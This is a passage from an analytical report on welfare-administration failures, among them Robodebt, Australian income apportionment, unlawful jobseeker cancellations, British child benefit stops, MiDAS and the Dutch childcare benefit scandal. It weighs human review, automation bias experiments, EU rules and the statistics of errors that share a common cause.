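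This is much better evidence about cause than the raw count, but researchers can match families only on what official registers record, which leaves out much of what happens in a home. Some of the comparison families may also have suffered the same recoveries without being recognised. An average can also hide a modest number of families in which debt led to an eviction or a breakdown, and then to a child's removal. The study is therefore evidence against the claim that the scandal caused most of these placements, but the scandal may still have caused some of them.

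Only the individual files could show what happened in a particular family. The government had promised to have them all reassessed, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that this would not happen for now. The programme interviewed a couple whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had recently come home from a foster family.

Children have also gone to court over the poverty they grew up in. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected mother, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The administration had reclaimed large sums from her for 2007 and for 2011 to 2017, partly by withholding her other benefits. The state had argued that its separate payments to children were enough.

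The court found that the state's liability to a parent does not automatically extend to the children. But it held that officials in this case could have foreseen that eight years of recoveries would leave the family in serious need, and that they should have taken the children's interests into account. The judges stressed that the case was exceptional and that other children could not automatically rely on it. They have not yet decided how much harm the children suffered, and they urged both sides to settle. On 3 December, three MPs submitted questions about the ruling to the state secretary (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

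## Three further cases that test the explanation

Robodebt and MiDAS each combined a bad rule with software that applied it quickly, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the rule and how much from the software. Three other cases help separate the two. In one, Australian officials made a mistake like Robodebt's for decades, largely by hand. In another, software kept cancelling benefits after the law had changed. In the third, journalists exposed a British data error within weeks.

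### Income apportionment in Australia

Long before Robodebt, staff at the same agency unlawfully spread people's wages across fortnights, using payslips instead of annual tax records. This method became known as income apportionment.

Until December 2020, the law counted wages in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" them. But an employer's pay period often began midway through a benefit fortnight, and many payslips did not show which days the person had worked. In those cases, staff divided the total evenly over the days the payslip covered, even if this moved some wages into another benefit fortnight. This was lawful for someone with regular hours and pay, but not for a casual worker with changing shifts.

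*Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's statement on the practice, gives the example of a casual worker whose A$1,400 payslip covers the last week of one benefit fortnight and the first week of the next. The worker earned A$1,120 in the first of these weeks and A$280 in the second. The table applies the 2017 Newstart rate and income thresholds to these wages.

| | First fortnight | Second fortnight | Total |
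|---|---|---|---|
| Wages actually earned | A$1,120 | A$280 | A$1,400 |
| Wages counted under apportionment | A$700 | A$700 | A$1,400 |
| Benefit due on actual wages | A$0 | A$448.20 | A$448.20 |
| Benefit due under apportionment | A$196.20 | A$196.20 | A$392.40 |

Apportionment creates a false debt of A$55.80, for the same reason that averaging overcharged people with uneven wages. The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025) gives a similar example, using 2020 rates, in which the false debt is A$62.70.

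Like averaging, the method could also favour the claimant. If the person had earned A$600 in the first week and nothing in the second, apportionment would have reduced their benefit by A$205.20 instead of the correct A$282.60.

Staff had software for the arithmetic, but Anderson attributed the mistake to decision-makers misapplying one section of the Social Security Act. He was satisfied that, unlike in Robodebt, the agencies had genuinely misunderstood the law.

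Anderson traced the practice back to at least 2003. Officials later told the Senate that it went back to at least 1991 and that they had not established when or why it began.

The agencies learned of the problem in October 2020, when a senator questioned the method at a hearing. Tribunals ruled against the method in early 2021, and later that year the agencies stopped raising and reviewing the affected debts. They did not tell the Ombudsman's office until early 2023, although it had been investigating complaints about the delayed reviews.

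In a second report, *Accountability in Action*, Anderson (2023) criticised them for still not knowing how many people were affected or by how much. By August 2023 about 108,000 reviews, requests for explanations and potential debts were on hold. The paused reviews had been waiting 427 days on average, against a target of 49.

The total was far larger. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that the practice may have affected 5.5 million debts, worth A$4.4 billion and owed at some point by about 3 million people. Staff found that about 63 per cent of a sample of 970 debts were probably affected. If the same share applied to the whole group, roughly 3.5 million debts would be affected, or well over 100,000 a year for three decades, which is comparable to Robodebt's annual scale.

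The individual errors were much smaller, however. When staff recalculated debts from the sample, the median change was less than A$100. About two-thirds of the debts fell and one-third rose. The Parliamentary Library notes that staff could recalculate only a minority of the sampled cases, so these results may not hold for the rest. But payslips covering a week to a month left much less room for error than a tax record covering a year.

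Even small errors could have serious consequences. The government contacted 159 people whose criminal prosecutions were affected by apportionment. In November 2023, two people convicted in such cases were serving custodial sentences. By December, prosecutors had withdrawn all the affected cases that were still in progress.

Recalculating millions of debts would have taken thousands of officials many years, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025). About 97 per cent of the debts had already been repaid, and their average age was 19 years. Instead of requiring recalculation, Parliament retrospectively validated the old calculations in a law that took effect on 5 December 2025. The law excluded Robodebt.

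That exclusion may not help everyone affected by Robodebt. Some people responded to its letters by sending in payslips, and the Parliamentary Library thinks staff probably used apportionment, another unlawful method, to recalculate many of their debts. The Library found it unclear how the new law applied to these people.

The law also set up compensation for people with affected debts from September 2003 onwards. They receive the full amount of a debt below A$200, and A$200, A$400 or A$600 for larger ones, according to Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*. The payment depends on the size of the debt, not the size of the error, so a person whose debt was too low can receive as much as one whose debt was too high. People have until 29 January 2027 to apply, with an extra year in special circumstances. CSMC (2026), an organisation for single mothers, warns that the payment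 does not cancel the debt.

Anglicare Australia, a charity network, objected that the law denied people proper consideration of their cases. The government's defence is reasonable when the error is a typical one of under A$100, but less reasonable when someone was prosecuted. Anderson's office was concerned that the bill did not deal with wrongful prosecutions.

Income apportionment weakens the claim that errors on this scale require automation, since officials can repeat a mistaken reading of the law for decades if nobody questions it. It also suggests that Robodebt's debts were so inaccurate mainly because the department used annual income totals, rather than because a computer divided them.

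### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australian jobseekers must apply for jobs and attend appointments to keep their benefits. Since July 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system, has recorded when they fail to do so and applied penalties. The employment department sets the policy, Services Australia pays the benefits, and private employment companies supervise most jobseekers.

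A jobseeker who misses an appointment without a valid reason can get a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. If it decides they can, they enter the "penalty zone", where the first failure costs a week's benefit and the second costs two weeks'. After a third, the system cancels the benefit, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. At 2025 rates, four weeks of JobSeeker, the main unemployment payment, came to at least A$1,430.

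An official at Services Australia looked at each of these failures, but only to decide whether the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the software cancelled the benefit immediately. This was lawful at first, because under the law the benefit "must" be reduced or cancelled in such cases.

In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may". Even if a person had no excuse, officials now had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. The agencies changed neither the software nor the procedure, and the system cancelled 964 people's benefits before the employment department stopped these cancellations in July 2024.

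The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found the cancellations unlawful. The software gave officials no opportunity to use their new discretion, and they did not try to. The report gives no figure for how many of the 964 would have kept their benefits if someone had considered their circumstances.

The employment department had drafted the amendment itself, believing it would support existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automated system worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording required. Services Australia asked in April 2021 about the removal of "must" and described a meeting on the bill as "critically important". The department replied that it did not expect any process to change, and there is no record that Services Australia pursued the question.

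The agencies' routine checks could not find the error because they tested whether the software followed the department's rules, but not whether those rules still followed the law. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising on something else. The department had draft advice by March 2024 but let the cancellations continue until July, and did not brief the Ombudsman's office until November. In the Ombudsman's view, the department had chosen to let jobseekers bear the risk.

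Parliament had also required the department to adopt a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards against failures like Robodebt that covered matters such as fairness, bias and human rights. The department drafted one but put it on hold after the Robodebt royal commission to wait for the government's wider reform work on automated decisions. More than three years after Parliament imposed the requirement, the department still had no framework.

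In April 2020 staff found another error in the software, which kept people in the penalty zone for too long, but the department did not fix it until 2023. The repairs for this and a related fault caused a new error, which applied 99 wrong penalties to 73 people. In June 2025 the consultants Deloitte could not give an assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

The employment department accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations and also suspended several other penalties. In a second report, in December 2025, the Ombudsman found that the department's approach to putting things right for people whose benefits it had unlawfully cancelled was unfair, according to ACOSS (2025), a welfare advocacy group that had complained about the system. The government then announced A$44 million for repairs. The Point (2026) reports that most of the money would go towards human decision-makers.

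In August 2026 the department was still identifying people who might be owed compensation, according to *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026). Duggan, who heads the department, expected to release a draft of the Digital Protections Framework that month. Some other suspensions and cancellations were due to resume on 26 October, but the kind that had affected the 964 people would stay on hold until at least early 2027.

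The amendment took effect before the royal commission began, so the commission's findings could not have prevented the original mistake. But the department found out about the problem two months after the commission reported and took almost ten months to act, which is strong evidence that it had not learned the commission's lessons. The case also weakens the idea that adding an official is enough, because the official was answering only one of the two questions that the law required to be answered.

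### British child benefit

In autumn 2025, according to press reports at the time, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested they had left the country for good. Parents who emigrate generally lose the benefit, while those on a short trip can normally keep it for up to eight weeks.

HMRC compared its list of claimants with border data held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. If the data showed a parent leaving but not coming back, HMRC treated this as a sign of emigration. But the records of return journeys were incomplete. Britain and Ireland have no routine passport checks between them, so a family could fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across the border without the data recording their return. The data also showed departures for some parents who had booked a flight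 but never boarded it.

HMRC had information that could have cleared many of them. Employers regularly report wages to it through the payroll tax system, and a parent who was still on a British payroll months after a holiday had probably not emigrated. HMRC checked these records during a pilot but dropped the check to streamline the process when it extended the scheme. It then stopped the payments and wrote to parents asking them to prove that they still lived in Britain. As under Robodebt, claimants had to disprove an inference that the agency could have tested itself.

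The Detail, an investigative news site in Belfast, reported in late October on families in Northern Ireland who had lost the benefit after a holiday. The Guardian followed up the story, and parents elsewhere in Britain came forward with similar accounts. Within days HMRC apologised and began reviewing all the cases against its payroll records. It also restored the payroll check for future cases and said it would give parents a month to reply before stopping their money.

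The review could quickly identify parents with ordinary jobs, but payroll records were less useful for parents who were self-employed or not working. Families also went without the money in the meantime. Even so, HMRC changed the process about two months after the wider scheme began, whereas the Australian government kept averaging incomes for almost three years after newspapers first reported on Robodebt.

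Several things made this error easier to expose. A parent at home with a child at the local school could see at once that the accusation was false, while a Robodebt claimant might need payslips from years before to be sure. The Dublin route also gave reporters a simple explanation that connected many families' stories. And HMRC could admit the check was faulty without abandoning the policy, because it could still stop benefit for people who had emigrated, whereas Robodebt's expected savings depended on income averaging.

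The British case strengthens the view that dropping a check can do more damage than automation itself, because the missing check was another comparison of records that a computer could have made. It also suggests that publicity stops an error early only if the agency is willing to admit the error.

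## Human review and deference: what the comparison shows

Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, took the royal commission's key message to be that "there should have been a human in the loop", meaning a person who checks the software's output before it affects anyone. Holmes did call the removal of people a key factor in the harm. In a passage of her report that Murray and colleagues reproduce, she criticises the online version for issuing debts without review, based on wrong or wrongly applied data. iTnews quotes her remedy, a system designed "with human agency at its centre".

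Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, apparently saw the lack of human review as only one cause of what went wrong. Only two of the commission's recommendations deal directly with automated decisions, and neither would require an official to decide each case. Thirteen concern government lawyers, and others cover tribunal rulings, the Ombudsman and the drafting of Cabinet proposals.

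### Error rates with and without staff

About 929,000 Robodebt reviews, or 81 per cent of the total, took place under the two later versions of the scheme, in which staff did more of the work. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) records 681,292 reviews under Employment Income Confirmation, which began in early 2017, and 247,459 under Check and Update Past Income. It records 220,439 under the earlier Online Compliance Intervention, in which software did nearly all the work. If removing people had caused most of the harm in Australia, the harm should have been concentrated in that earlier version.

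The count is of reviews, many of which ended without a debt. It also leaves out 2015–16, when compliance officers averaged incomes by hand. But officials still used averaging in more than half of the debts they calculated from 2017–18 onwards, so bringing staff back did not end the practice.

Staff arguably did so little in the later versions that these were still effectively automated. The department had brought staff back without having them get and check payroll records, which had been the slow part of their job. The pace of reviews supports this. Over 33 months, the later versions completed about 28,000 reviews a month, roughly 17 times the rate of the old manual check. If an officer had needed just one working day to get and check the payroll records for each review, that pace would have occupied about 1,400 officers.

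Michigan offers a closer comparison because the same agency re-examined both kinds of fraud finding. By Charette's totals, 85 per cent of the fully automatic findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those in which staff had some part. Earlier figures show a similar gap. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 findings with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them (47.5 per cent), compared with 93 per cent in its first review of automatic findings.

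The error rate was about half as high when a person took part. That doesn't prove that human involvement reduced errors, because the agency did not assign cases at random. Staff may have taken part more often when a claimant or employer had sent evidence, and those cases would have been easier to get right. "Some part" could also mean anything from one step to nearly all of them.

The agency attributed 72 per cent of its 6,872 reversals to having averaged wages over a quarter. Without those cases, it would have reversed about 1,900 of the 14,454 findings, or 13 per cent. Most of the errors in the staffed cases therefore came from a method the agency had given its staff, and an examiner who applied it carefully would have reached the same wrong answer as MiDAS.

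In another 15 per cent of the reversals, about 1,030 findings, officials had reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5 per cent, they considered information that had arrived after the original decision. These cases are some of the best evidence for human review, since officials corrected the findings simply by asking the claimant or reading the new information.

In the Netherlands, officials handled the files throughout, so there is no automated group to compare with, and in CAF 11 their review was hardly a safeguard. Officials aren't especially accurate elsewhere either. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of refusals of food stamps, the American benefit for buying groceries, are incorrect. It also cites estimated error rates of 20 to 40 per cent in a federal workers' compensation system. Neither figure is about fraud findings,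 so they can't be compared directly with Michigan's, but they are a reason not to assume that decisions were sound before computers made them.

### Experiments on computer advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) looked for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers with the help of a performance prediction that other evidence contradicted. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer to advice because it comes from a computer, the algorithm group should have followed the prediction more often.

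Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's in either the first study, with 605 participants, or the second, with 904. The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence".

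They recruited 1,345 civil servants for the third study, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They again found no automation bias, and this time they found no selective adherence either. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had not tested civil servants before the scandal, so civil servants may have been just as alert then.

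Dutch police officers behaved more like the participants in the second study. *‘Just like I thought’* tested them with a mock system for predicting crime. Officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explaining a recommendation did not make them trust it more. An officer with sound instincts might therefore catch a bad recommendation, but prejudice could as easily lead an officer to reject a good one. The CAF 11 officials opened each file expecting to find a fault, so they were poorly placed to notice that nothing was wrong.

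*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a larger experiment that tested whether professionals would resist a system they knew could discriminate. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models, which used gender and nationality among other details, strongly favoured men, so the comparison also included "fair" models trained without gender or nationality.

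Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Some worked alone, some had advice from a fair model, and some had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how an applicant they had picked had performed. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either kind of model, so the warning made no visible difference. The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, because the professionals overrode it in favour of applicants they preferred. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model.

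A conference summary by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reports that people followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases. This is hardly blind obedience, because someone who ignored the advice could match it about half the time by chance when choosing between two applicants. But people were no more sceptical of the biased model than of the fair one. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

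In the experiment closest to benefit work, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (*LLMs in social services*, 2026) gave 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and whether they have a disability. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 per cent.

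Caseworkers without a chatbot correctly answered 49 per cent of the questions, which the researchers had deliberately made hard. Those with the most accurate chatbots, which were right at least 96 per cent of the time, scored about 76 per cent. Even the least accurate chatbots raised the average to 57 per cent.

The results by question difficulty are more worrying than the averages. When the chatbot was wrong, it cut accuracy by two-thirds on the questions that unaided caseworkers had found easiest. For example, a caseworker with a 75 per cent chance of answering correctly alone would have only about a 25 per cent chance after a bad suggestion. Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On the hardest questions, those with a perfect chatbot scored only 65 per cent, though copying it would have given them full marks. Gosciak and colleagues call this gap the "AI underreliance plateau".

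More than a third of the participants failed a check for careful reading. The researchers kept them in the main results, reasoning that caseworkers' attention is also divided in real life. The participants were caseworkers who advise applicants but do not decide claims, and the study did not involve real families or a real backlog.

Together, the experiments suggest that people are bad at telling good advice from bad, and more receptive to advice that fits what they already believe. They do not show that people generally obey computers. But the benefit cases differ from the experiments. In the food stamp experiment, a caseworker who knew the rules well could spot the chatbot's mistakes. In Robodebt, the department's instructions were themselves wrong, so an officer who knew them well would have averaged the income.

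### Can a requirement for human review make things worse?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, thinks it can. In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, and that agencies can then use the requirement to justify faulty systems. An agency can point to the official who signs off each case, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

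In both Robodebt after early 2017 and the unlawful jobseeker cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework, officials took part but did not stop the unlawful decisions.

These reviewers arguably never had a fair chance. Review can work if the official has the evidence, enough time to examine it and the authority to reach a different result. Officers who eventually saw payslips made large cuts to Robodebt debts, and Michigan's staff cleared people after talking to them.

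In *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), Carney contrasts Robodebt with a Swedish student benefit programme in which case officers explained the problem and let students correct wrong information straight away. He also compares the software that several countries use to predict long-term unemployment. Caseworkers in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia have the final say over how to use the prediction, but those in Australia have little room to override it, and a fuller assessment usually requires special circumstances.

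Caseworkers' authority can be hard to preserve once software is in place. *The Automated Welfare State* describes research on a new welfare system in Ontario, where caseworkers found that they were no longer really making the decisions and devised complicated workarounds to recover some of their discretion. A rule requiring only that a human decide would still have been met on paper.

Dutch officials had the parents' files but read the law as giving them no authority to reclaim less than the full amount. Even a sympathetic official with plenty of time to review a file would have had to send the same bill.

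Green could fairly answer that good review is expensive and uses up the savings that made automation attractive, so an agency will be tempted to keep the reviewer and drop the conditions. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve it. That is compatible with the reply, and both sides want to know whether reviewers catch errors. A benefit agency could find out cheaply by slipping cases with known mistakes into the reviewers' work.

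### How European rules measure up

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. National law can authorise exceptions, provided it protects the people affected. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a decision still counts as solely automated if human involvement is only token. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

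That covers evidence and authority, at least on paper, but not time. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly closed another gap by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An organisation therefore cannot always avoid the rule by having a person make the final decision.

The rule would have seriously hindered MiDAS when it ran automatically. It would have done much less to limit Robodebt's later versions, and almost nothing to limit the Dutch policy of all-or-nothing recovery, which officials applied.

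The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override it. Agencies must choose overseers with the right training and authority, and support them. These duties were postponed and will not apply to benefit systems until December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

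These requirements are sensible, but warning people about bias may achieve little, since a plain warning made no visible difference in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues. The Act also does not cap how many cases an overseer handles, or require an agency to show by experiment that its overseers catch errors.

The Act's scope is a more basic problem. According to its preamble, the Act should not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt divided one number by another, and MiDAS followed logic trees that the agency had drawn up, so the Act probably would not cover either. It is more likely to cover the Dutch risk model, which learned from past applications, but that model caused far less of the financial ruin than the recovery rule did.

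### Three kinds of deference

Deference is broader than automation bias, because officials can also accept a legal opinion or a superior's assurance without testing it. Both are common in the three cases.

There is surprisingly little direct evidence of trust in software, although it is the easiest kind of trust to imagine. One possible example is the compliance officer who concluded that "Ms H" had worked all year, when the department's own records showed otherwise. Michigan's director was probably right that MiDAS did what the agency expected, so her misplaced trust was in the agency's rules, not the software.

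Trust in an official reading of the law did more to keep the practices going, because each institution could rely on another. The Dutch tax administration cited the highest court, which cited what it believed parliament had intended. In Australia the Ombudsman relied on Social Services, and both departments then relied on the Ombudsman. Anyone who joined late would have seen several apparently independent assurances, though none of these institutions had properly checked the law.

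The Dutch government adopted proportional recovery within two months of the court's reinterpretation of the law in October 2019, and Australia ended averaging soon after the Solicitor-General's advice. This suggests that the earlier misreadings of the law mattered, but they are not a complete explanation. Averaging would have produced equally inaccurate debts even if Parliament had legalised it in 2015.

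Obedience to superiors is harder to measure because it leaves fewer documents. Carney traces Robodebt to officials' efforts to meet savings targets, in a public service that had become too politicised to resist. He cites Andrew Podger, who told the royal commission that the service had an "overly responsive" culture. He also cites the social policy scholar Paul Henman, who argues that Robodebt was not a failure of technology at all. Dutch benefits managers also had a savings target. Michigan's examiners had no known comparable target, but the agency was planning large job cuts and its consultants were urging it to find more fraud.

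In practice, these kinds of deference overlap. Officials who relied on the 2017 Social Services legal opinion trusted a reading of the law that was partly a product of pressure.

Not everyone was deferring. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a political party's account, says that the former heads of the two Australian departments at first blamed poor communication between their departments, and that the royal commission rejected this explanation. Whoever deleted a legal warning from the Cabinet proposal understood it, but the deletion worked only because the people who read the proposal took it on trust.

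Several of Holmes's recommendations address these weaknesses without requiring any change to software. Legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation should accompany the proposal when it goes to other departments and ministers. If Social Services decides not to finalise a draft legal opinion, it should record why within three months. Front-line staff should have a proper way to report problems, and senior staff should spend some time doing front-line work.

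### How long the warnings took

The table gives the earliest documented warning about each practice, including two of the later cases for comparison. Earlier warnings may have gone unrecorded.

| Practice | First documented warning | Who received it | What they did | What stopped the practice | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt averaging | Late 2014: in-house lawyers doubted that it was lawful | Officials in both departments | Removed averaging from the written proposal but kept it in the scheme | The Solicitor-General's advice and the Amato case, November 2019 | About 5 years |
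| MiDAS automatic fraud findings | Date unclear: the head of policy advised against using logic trees | Superiors at the agency | Ignored the advice, by his account | The director's order, August 2015 | Unclear; the findings ran for 1 year 10 months |
| Dutch all-or-nothing recovery | 2012: the tax administration raised the effects of strict enforcement | Ministry of Social Affairs | Left the rule in place | Two Council of State rulings, October 2019 | About 7 years |
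| Australian jobseeker cancellations | September 2023: outside lawyers noticed a conflict with the amended law | Employment department | Obtained draft advice but let cancellations continue | The department's own decision, July 2024 | About 10 months |
| British child benefit stops | October 2025: press reports about families in Northern Ireland | HMRC | Apologised and began reviewing every case | HMRC's decision to restore the payroll check | Days to weeks |

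The Dutch figure would be 15 years if counted from 2004, when the Council of State asked for a hardship clause, but the Council was advising on a bill rather than warning about a practice. The MiDAS consultants had suggested leaving the decision to an examiner, which was also a kind of warning.

In the two slowest cases, the people who received the warning had a legal argument for continuing, and they stopped only when an authority they could not easily overrule made them. Michigan's director could order an end to the automatic findings without waiting for a court or giving up the search for fraud. Officials who reviewed individual files did not stop any of the five practices, although reports from Michigan's staff prompted the director's order.

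### Why correcting individual cases did not change the rule

Australia relies heavily on tribunals to correct official mistakes, and people who took Robodebt cases to the tribunal often won. But Carney, who sat on it, calculates that only about one debt in 2,000 got that far. That is roughly 400 cases, or about 1 per cent of the tribunal's first-level social security work. He uses the royal commission's totals of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people, which are higher than the figures in the 2026 settlement judgment.

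Cases this rare are hard to recognise as a pattern, especially when different members hear them and nobody publishes the results. The department did not label them as Robodebt cases, so to find them for the royal commission, staff had to search debt files by hand for suspiciously steady runs of fortnightly earnings.

Claimants had to go through an internal review before they could go to the tribunal. According to *The Automated Welfare State*, internal reviewers tended to look for basic mistakes, such as someone being wrongly recorded as part of a couple. The debt calculations came as printouts full of acronyms, which even tribunal members had to decode before considering the substance. A reviewer short of time could easily confirm the arithmetic without noticing that the income figures were invented.

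When a claimant won, the department recalculated the debt, and nobody then had a reason to appeal to a court that could rule for everyone. Dutch parents who settled during a hearing similarly withdrew their appeals. This could suit the agencies even if they had not planned it from the start, although Carney argues that the Australian government deliberately "gamed" the tribunal by not appealing decisions it had lost.

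Michigan's experience was somewhat different, perhaps because so many people appealed. The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, and the director stopped the automatic findings four months later. That many appeals are harder to treat as unrelated mistakes, though the timing doesn't prove that they caused her order.

The Dutch legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester has studied why the usual checks fail in automated welfare systems. In Carney's summary of his work, agencies pay too little attention to legality and proportionality when designing a system. Afterwards, outsiders cannot see how it works, and claimants face complicated procedures without legal aid. Politicians, meanwhile, want strict conditions on benefits and often have limited interest in examining the algorithms. The sociologist Robert van Krieken is blunter about Robodebt, describing a "systemic, wilful ignorance" in the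 relationship between law, bureaucracy and politics.

Bouwmeester's explanation would apply even if everyone acted in good faith, while van Krieken's implies that people preferred not to know. The Robodebt evidence supports both, since some officials never saw the tribunal rulings and others saw them and carried on. The Dutch case fits Bouwmeester's explanation better, at least for the judges, who knew what they had decided but for years did not realise how many families their decisions affected.

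A court ruling on the law can work much faster. In 1977 Australia's High Court ruled on a government policy of refusing school leavers unemployment benefit over the summer. The barrister Peter Hanks has pointed out that the case took only months, at a time when most of the modern system of administrative review did not yet exist. For four years, Robodebt's claimants lacked a case that the government could not settle, ignore or keep quiet.

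The tribunal that replaced the old one in 2024 has new powers to deal with this. Its leaders can refer a problem that affects many people to the department, the minister or the revived Administrative Review Council, and the agency must report within three months on what it has done. The first referral, in December 2024, concerned income apportionment, and in March 2025 the council decided not to hold an inquiry. The unlawful jobseeker cancellations were not discovered through the tribunal.

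## How far one error spread, and what that implies for AI systems

The Australian government planned to apply Robodebt to more than 850,000 possible overpayments identified between 2010 and 2013, LSJ reports. At the old pace of about 20,000 investigations a year, compliance officers would have needed more than 42 years to investigate them all. Just before Christmas 2016, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.

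Comparing those two figures gives a 52-fold increase, but the weekly one counts notices at the busiest time and the yearly one counts finished investigations. It is fairer to compare completed reviews, which the later versions of the scheme carried out at about 17 times the old rate.

### The three cases side by side

The Australian totals below come from Beach, the judge who approved the 2026 settlement. The others come mainly from the agencies' own counts.

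| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrongly pursued | About 433,000 billed without a proper legal basis | Probably somewhat under 40,000 accused of fraud | 43,753 parents recognised as victims by the end of 2025 |
| Money | At least A$1.763 billion demanded, about A$751 million recovered | More than $20 million refunded by 2020 | No reliable total for wrongful recoveries |
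| Duration | July 2015 to November 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 | At least 2011 to October 2019, while the highest court upheld full repayment |
| Error rate | Unknown for the amounts; all the debts in the total lacked a legal basis | 93 per cent of about 22,000 fully automatic findings, in the agency's own review | Unknown |
| Decisions a year before the change | About 20,000 investigations | Fewer than 5,400 fraud cases | No comparable figure |
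| Decisions a year after it | About 340,000 reviews; more than 20,000 notices a week at the end of 2016 | 26,882 fraud cases in 2014 | About 2,800 benefits reduced to zero |

The first row can't be used to rank the cases by size, because it counts people billed unlawfully in one case, people wrongly accused of lying in another, and parents who qualified for compensation in the third. The amounts of money are also hard to compare, because the Australian figures are amounts demanded and recovered, while the Michigan figure is the amount the state gave back.

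Comparing each agency's pace before and after is safer than comparing agencies with each other. Michigan opened fraud cases about five times as fast as before, and Australia's pace increased far more. The Netherlands had no sudden increase, but at 2,800 a year, officials would have reduced more than 22,000 annual awards to zero in eight years, some of them correctly. A faulty rule that is applied slowly can still affect a great many people if nobody changes it.

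### Why a shared rule is more dangerous than separate mistakes

If an agency makes 100,000 decisions, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, it should expect about 1,000 errors. If the errors are independent, for example because different officials occasionally misread a payslip, the standard deviation (how far the total typically strays from 1,000) is the square root of 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 31. The agency will almost certainly make between 900 and 1,100 errors.

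Now suppose that all 100,000 decisions depend on one rule, which has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and that a wrong rule makes every decision wrong. The expected number of errors is still 1,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000.

| | Independent mistakes | One shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | About 31 | About 9,950 |
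| Chance of no wrong decisions | Practically zero | 99 per cent |
| Chance that all 100,000 are wrong | Practically zero | 1 per cent |

Most real agencies fall between these extremes. If every pair of decisions has the same correlation ρ, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the number of errors in n decisions is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where p is the probability of an error in each decision. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 31 to about 995. Even a weak common cause, such as an ambiguous guideline that misleads a few officials, can therefore add more variance than all the unrelated slips combined.

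Even if the average number of errors is the same, it matters to an agency whether they are spread over many years or come all at once, partly because it can plan for about 1,000 errors a year by hiring enough people to hear appeals. No agency keeps enough staff to hear 100,000 in one year, as Michigan's backlog of appeals showed.

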